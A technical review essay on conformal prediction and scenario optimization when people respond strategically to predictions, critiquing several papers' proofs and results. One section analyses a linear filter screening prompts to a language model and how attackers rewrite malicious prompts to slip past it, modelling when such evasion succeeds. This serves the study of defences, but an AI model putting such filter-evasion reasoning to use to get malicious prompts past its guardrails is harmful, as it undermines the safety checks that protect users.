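*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) adapts conformal prediction to people who try to keep an unwelcome label out of the predicted set. A spammer, for instance, wants the set for an email to exclude "spam". The user lists the possible responses. For each calibration case, the method computes the highest nonconformity score that any listed response could produce, then sets the threshold from these worst-case scores as in standard conformal prediction. If the original cases are exchangeable, so are the worst-case scores, and the ranking argument applies. The predicted set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whichever listed response the person chooses.

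They also give a version that holds with a stated confidence. It uses the same loose correction as Hoeffding's inequality, but the exact binomial condition also works for worst-case scores.

The user can list the responses by assuming that people maximize their benefit minus their cost, then adding weaker versions of each response, down to doing nothing. The user can also simulate a person who repeatedly tries a few small changes and keeps the best. The responses may depend on how the model scores cases but not on the calibrated threshold. To allow for people who know the threshold, the user can include the best response to every possible threshold, which usually enlarges the predicted sets.

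Csillag and colleagues tested a 90% target on records of students at risk of dropping out, emails and online shopping. They used one model trained in the ordinary way and another retrained on people's responses. With responses based on benefits and costs, the results were:

| Data and model | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, strategic method | Increase in average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
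| Students, ordinary model | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Students, retrained model | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Emails, ordinary model | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Emails, retrained model | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Shopping, ordinary model | 44% | 89% | 0.14 |
| Shopping, retrained model | 64% | 89% | 0.08 |

An email has only two possible labels, so an average increase of 1.06 suggests that the strategic method returned both labels for most emails. Returning both labels keeps the coverage guarantee but doesn't help filter spam. Retraining the model reduced the problem more than calibration alone could.

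For a spam filter, the errors that matter are spam messages whose set excludes "spam". Csillag and colleagues also give a version that calibrates on each label separately, which limits the share of spammers who can avoid the "spam" label with any listed response.

The guarantee doesn't cover responses that the user failed to list. Coverage can then fall by the average total variation distance between what people do and the closest listed response. If the listed response is a gain of exactly 5 points and applicants really gain 5.1, this distance is 100%, even though the threshold may be almost right. If the listed response is a random gain between 0 and 10 points and the real gain is between 1 and 11, the distance is 10%. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding randomness to the listed responses. But this improves the bound only if people's real responses are random too, because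 the distance between a spread-out distribution and a single value is also 100%. Raising the threshold slightly, as in robust conformal prediction, is better for small errors like the 0.1 points.

In the experiments, the guarantee always held when people made less effort than the model assumed. It often failed when they made more, unless the model already allowed for so much effort that any more hardly changed the scores.

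The method also assumes that people change only the data they present, not the outcome. This is reasonable for spammers but not for a borrower who pays off a credit card to raise a score, since that borrower has also become less likely to default.

In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) allow for errors in the response model during retraining. In each round, they choose the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over a range of distributions around the estimated response to the previous rule. They prove that this converges to a stable rule. In a strategic classification experiment, it converged faster than ordinary retraining and did better on new data. Their result concerns average loss, so it doesn't certify a violation probability.

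### Scenario programs that change their own data

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, published in March, avoid modelling the responses. They look for a self-consistent decision x*, which minimizes cost(y) over all decisions y that satisfy

P_{x*}{f(y, z) > 0} ≤ ε,

where P_{x*} is the distribution of cases z that deploying x* produces. In each round, the designer deploys the current decision, draws fresh scenarios from the resulting distribution, solves the scenario program and deploys the solution.

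Let K be the most that the best reply to the data can change per unit change in the deployed decision. If K is below 1, each round of solving the exact problem would multiply the distance from x* by at most K. Zhu and Han's main theorem is that the sampled version also converges to x* with probability 1, provided the number of scenarios grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

They also claim that a self-consistent decision exists even without a limit on K. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of best replies to each decision to be convex. They don't show that it is convex, and it isn't always. Suppose a decision between 0 and 1 has to suit 90% of cases and should be as close to 0.5 as possible. For 80% of cases, any decision is suitable. The other 20% are split between cases that need a decision of at most about 0.3 and cases that need one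 of at least about 0.7. If the deployed decision is above 0.5, more of them need a low one, and if it is below 0.5, more need a high one. The best reply to any decision above 0.5 is then about 0.3, and the best reply to any decision below 0.5 is about 0.7. At 0.5, both replies are optimal but 0.5 isn't permitted, so no self-consistent decision exists. This example meets all the stated conditions if the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 vary slightly between cases.

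The convergence theorem doesn't use Kakutani's result, but its argument doesn't establish that K is finite. The argument bounds the square of the movement in the best reply, so it limits the movement itself only to a multiple of the square root of the change in the deployed decision. For small enough changes, that square root is larger than any fixed multiple of the change. Engineers would have to check K < 1 separately for each application.

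The theorem also assumes that the scenario solution approaches the exact one as the number of scenarios grows, which can fail. Suppose cases are uniform between 0 and 1, and the decision must be at least as large as 95% of them, so the exact solution is 0.95. A scenario program enforces every sampled constraint, so it returns the largest sampled case, which averages 0.999 with 1,000 scenarios and approaches 1 with more. The rounds may still converge, but to a more cautious decision than x*. Discarding about 5% of the scenarios in each round would fix this example.

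### A guardrail that provokes its attackers

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a filter that screens prompts to a language model. The filter turns each prompt into a list of numbers ξ and computes a weighted sum ⟨w, ξ⟩, which should be positive for harmless prompts and negative for malicious ones. The margin by which it classifies a prompt correctly is y⟨w, ξ⟩, where y is 1 for harmless prompts and −1 for malicious ones. The program finds the smallest weights that give nearly every prompt a margin of at least 1.

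Attackers then rewrite their prompts to get through the filter. In the article, an attacker maximizes y⟨w, ξ⟩ minus a penalty for distorting the prompt, but the first term has the wrong sign. For a malicious prompt, y⟨w, ξ⟩ is the margin by which the filter blocks it, so maximizing it makes the attacker easier to catch. An attacker who wants to get through would maximize −y⟨w, ξ⟩ minus the penalty.

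With the sign corrected, a working filter may not exist. In Zhu and Han's example of a response, attackers who face weights of size r move their prompts by r/(λ + κr), where λ and κ describe the cost of rewriting. Larger weights provoke more rewriting, but the distance never reaches 1/κ. Suppose all but the permitted share of malicious prompts start at least a distance m from the filter's boundary. The filter can still block them if some r satisfies

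rm − r²/(λ + κr) ≥ 1.

If m is greater than 1/κ, large enough weights always work. If m is smaller, suitable weights exist only if λ(1 − √(1 − κm))² ≥ κ². Both statements assume that the harmless prompts lie far enough away on the other side.

For λ = κ = 1 and m = 2, repeated retraining gives weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.615 and 0.618, after which the weight hardly changes. For m = 0.8, the weight rises from 1.25 to 4.1. The attackers then move slightly more than 0.8 and cross the boundary, so the next program has no solution along this direction.

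In Zhu and Han's simulation, the filter and the prompts converged within a few rounds. Zhu and Han do not report how many malicious prompts got through, and it is unclear whether the simulated attackers followed the formula with the wrong sign. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the method can stop real attackers.

### Coverage at equilibrium

In November, *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examined what a conformal certificate can guarantee once retraining has settled. The paper defines equilibrium-valid coverage as coverage of at least 1 − α on the data that the stable rule produces. The sensitivity L is the most the data distribution can move, in total variation, per unit change in the deployed rule.

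Suppose, for example, that receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by 10 percentage points. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants between the old threshold and the new one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and their density is at most 3, L is at most 0.1 × 3, or 0.3.

The main positive result is a transfer theorem. The bank retrains until its rule is within a distance ε of the stable rule (here ε is a distance, not a violation probability). It deploys that rule, collects fresh calibration data and sets a conformal threshold. Coverage at equilibrium is then at least

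1 − α − Lε.

The proof applies the total variation penalty to the two distributions, which differ by at most Lε. If L = 0.5 and the bank's rule is within ε = 0.04 of the stable one, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

Getting close to the stable rule takes more data as L increases, because feedback magnifies errors. In the earlier example, the default rate was 10% + θ/2 and the stable value was 20%. If the bank misjudges the 10% as 11%, it will expect a stable value of 22%, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of two. In general, the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Since halving an error takes four times as much data, the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L)².

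Mahrous and Di Pietro checked this in simulations with L from 0 to 0.7. They recorded how many cases it took to bring the excess failure rate at equilibrium below 2 percentage points, and fitted the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97. Because of the constant term, the measured increase is smaller than the theoretical one:

| L | Growth of errors | Data needed, in theory | Data needed, from the fitted formula |
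|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 times | outside the range tested |

Another simulation deployed rules at various distances from equilibrium. Coverage depended mainly on the product Lε, and stayed above the lower bound of 1 − α − Lε for values of Lε up to 0.3.

They also used a public credit-scoring dataset with simulated manipulation. As manipulation increased, the coverage of a conformal method calibrated on historical data fell well below its 90% target, while their method stayed close to 90% by using wider intervals. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from retraining to equilibrium. A bank that kept its old model and recalibrated after people had responded might have done as well.

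### Two environments that no sample can separate

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both equilibrium-valid coverage and informative sets, meaning sets that exclude at least one possible outcome, in every environment. The proof uses two environments that look almost the same but have opposite equilibria.

The bank again predicts a single default rate θ. In the first environment, the true rate is 0.01 percentage points above θ, up to a maximum of 99.99%. In the second, it is 0.01 points below θ, down to a minimum of 0.01%. Retraining therefore slowly raises the prediction to 99.99% in the first environment and lowers it to 0.01% in the second. The only informative set with 95% coverage is {default} at the first equilibrium and {no default} at the second.

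Suppose the bank observes 1,000 borrowers, choosing its predictions however it likes. Imagine running its procedure in both environments with the same random numbers. Each borrower's outcome differs between the two with probability at most 0.02%, so the probability that any of the 1,000 outcomes differs is at most 20%. In at least 80% of runs, the bank therefore sees identical data and returns the same set in both environments. If it always returns an informative set, it is right at most 60% of the time in at least one of them. More data doesn't help, because for any sample size we can choose environments that are closer together. An environment with L = 1 also satisfies any looser limit, so the same pair covers every L above 1. (Mahrous and Di Pietro use an information-theoretic argument to reach the same conclusion.)

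In their simulation of this construction, the procedure failed in every run for most sample sizes, nearly always by returning both labels. The failure rate dipped to about 74% with 500 cases and 89% with 1,000. They attribute the dip to the environments being further apart when the sample is small. If that were the reason, the procedure should have failed even less often with 100 cases, but it failed every time.

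The construction is more informative than the theorem. Taken literally, the theorem also holds at L = 0, because if a fair coin decides whether each borrower defaults, whatever the bank predicts, no set that excludes an outcome can have 95% coverage. The construction's two environments present a different difficulty. Each has a valid informative set at equilibrium, but the bank can't find out which set it needs.

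The lower bound on data for L below 1 has a similar weakness. Its proof is meant to show that no procedure required to return informative sets can improve on the 1/(1 − L)² data requirement, but one of the proof's two environments has no valid informative set. Such a procedure would fail there even if the environment were known. The errors are magnified, but this proof doesn't establish a minimum amount of data for coverage.

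### What L measures

The value of L depends on how one measures the distance between rules. In the two environments above, L = 1 because θ runs from 0 to 1. If the bank measures θ in percentage points, L is 0.01, well below the supposed threshold, but the environments are exactly as hard to tell apart as before.

The choice of distance also affects the claim that retraining works whenever L is below 1. Suppose a bank chooses among three models, A, B and C, and sets the distance between any two of them to 2. Total variation can't exceed 1, so L is at most 0.5 however borrowers respond. Their responses to A may still make B the best model, and their responses to B may make A the best. Retraining then alternates between A and B and never reaches C, even if C is stable. This contradicts Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem for finite sets of models, which requires only L < 1 and mild conditions on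 the loss.

Their theorem for continuous models uses Lβ/γ instead of L, but β measures only how the loss changes with the rule. When the bank measures θ in percentage points, β = γ, so the theorem predicts rapid convergence in environments where retraining moves θ by only 0.01 points per round. The original condition for performative prediction avoids this error because its β also covers how the gradient changes with the data, as in Jia and colleagues' definition. A threshold of 1 is meaningful only for the whole loop, in which a change in the rule changes the data and the data then change the next rule.

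The distance between parameters is a particularly poor choice for neural networks, since two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data distribution depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters.

Mahrous and Di Pietro say that if each person's response changes gradually with the rule, L is at most the rate of that change. This holds for average movement but not for total variation. Suppose a change in the rule leads every applicant to gain one more point. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the total variation distance between the old and new scores is about 4%. If every applicant started with the same score, the distance is 100%, even if they gain only a thousandth of a point.

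A smooth distribution of original scores doesn't solve this, because manipulation can create spikes. At the bank with a threshold of 60, suppose that 12% of applicants would have scored between 55 and 60 without manipulation but now score exactly 60. If the bank raises the threshold to 60.1, nearly all of them score exactly 60.1 instead. Any increase in the threshold, however small, reduces the probability of scoring exactly 60 from 12% to zero, so no finite L can describe this response.

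The Wasserstein distance handles this better. If about 2.4% of applicants have original scores in each one-point interval near the threshold, raising the threshold by 0.1 points moves scores by only about 0.024 points on average. Most work on performative prediction, including *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), defines sensitivity this way. But a limit on average movement doesn't directly limit the loss of coverage. Using the μ/R penalty from adversarial scenario optimization with R = 1 point, the bank would lose 2.4 percentage points of coverage and also have to count everyone within a point of the boundary as a possible failure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data distribution doesn't change continuously with the rule, as can happen when people respond in jumps.

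### Safety before equilibrium

Neither Zhu and Han nor Mahrous and Di Pietro guarantee that the rules deployed on the way to equilibrium are safe. In Zhu and Han's method, each scenario certificate describes the data produced by the previous decision. Their assumptions would support a weaker guarantee for the new decision. Under those assumptions, any decision's violation probability changes by at most L_P per unit change in the deployed decision, so the new decision's violation probability is at most ε plus L_P times the size of the latest step. If L_P = 0.5 and a round changes the decision by 0.2, the limit for that round rises from 5% to 15%.

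Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, build this kind of penalty into the choice of each new threshold. The bank starts with a rule that can't cause a loss, such as sending every application to a human reviewer, and relaxes it in steps. It may move from a threshold t to a lower threshold t′ only if

estimated risk at t′ + sampling margin + τ(t − t′) ≤ α,

where the estimate uses data collected under t, and τ is at least as large as the most that risk can change through people's responses, per unit change in the threshold. With τ = 1.4, lowering the threshold by 0.05 uses up 7 percentage points of the permitted risk. With confidence 1 − β, every rule along the way meets the limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the same approach to narrow a car's margin around pedestrians.

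Li and colleagues tested it on credit data in which applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that got them approved. They set a 30% limit, with 90% confidence, on the share of applicants who were approved automatically and then defaulted, using 2,000 applicants per round. The share stayed within the limit when τ was at least 1.38, their estimate of the true sensitivity, and for some smaller values.

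Li and colleagues' method doesn't require a sensitivity below 1. This is consistent with Mahrous and Di Pietro's result because the method limits the risk under each deployed rule instead of predicting an equilibrium, and the bank can always fall back on human review. If τ is large or data are scarce, the method may never move away from the starting rule. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling a risk isn't the same as covering outcomes, but the two coincide if the loss is 1 when the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues' proof needs a continuous loss, so applying it to this loss requires a small approximation.

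### Hopeful and sceptical readings

On an optimistic reading, engineers can measure and reduce feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L in pilot deployments and collecting more data if it is below 1. If it is higher, they recommend limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions. A bank could increase loan sizes gradually with applicants' scores, so that crossing any one threshold gains an applicant little. Gradual rules also discourage applicants from bunching at a threshold, which makes the theory's assumptions more plausible.

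A sceptic would reply that a pilot can't establish the bound. No finite sample can show that two continuous distributions are close in total variation, and a pilot shows only how people respond to the rules it tests. Attackers may also take months to find a weakness, or wait until a system is in wide use. Most of this theory assumes that the data depend only on the current rule, but people remember earlier ones. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's framework, people respond to the predictor but not to the conformal threshold added afterwards. If the threshold decides who gets a loan, applicants will respond to it too, and the calibration data will be out of date as soon as the bank applies the threshold.

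The sceptic has a strong case against certifying a future equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out certifying a rule already in use. If the bank deploys a prediction of 1% and stops retraining, the default rate is 0.99% in one of the two environments and 1.01% in the other, so {no default} has about 99% coverage in both. The impossibility result applies only if the bank wants a guarantee for the equilibrium, which would take about 5,000 rounds of retraining to reach from 50%, or more than 400 years at one round a month.

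The bank doesn't need to estimate L if it holds a rule fixed until people have responded and then tests it on fresh cases. Ninety new independent cases without a failure are enough to certify the usual 5% limit, however strongly people reacted to the rule. The bank has to repeat the test whenever it changes the rule. If attackers keep searching for ways through the filter, it also has to repeat the test while the rule stays the same, because each result applies only to the attacks in use when the bank collected its sample.
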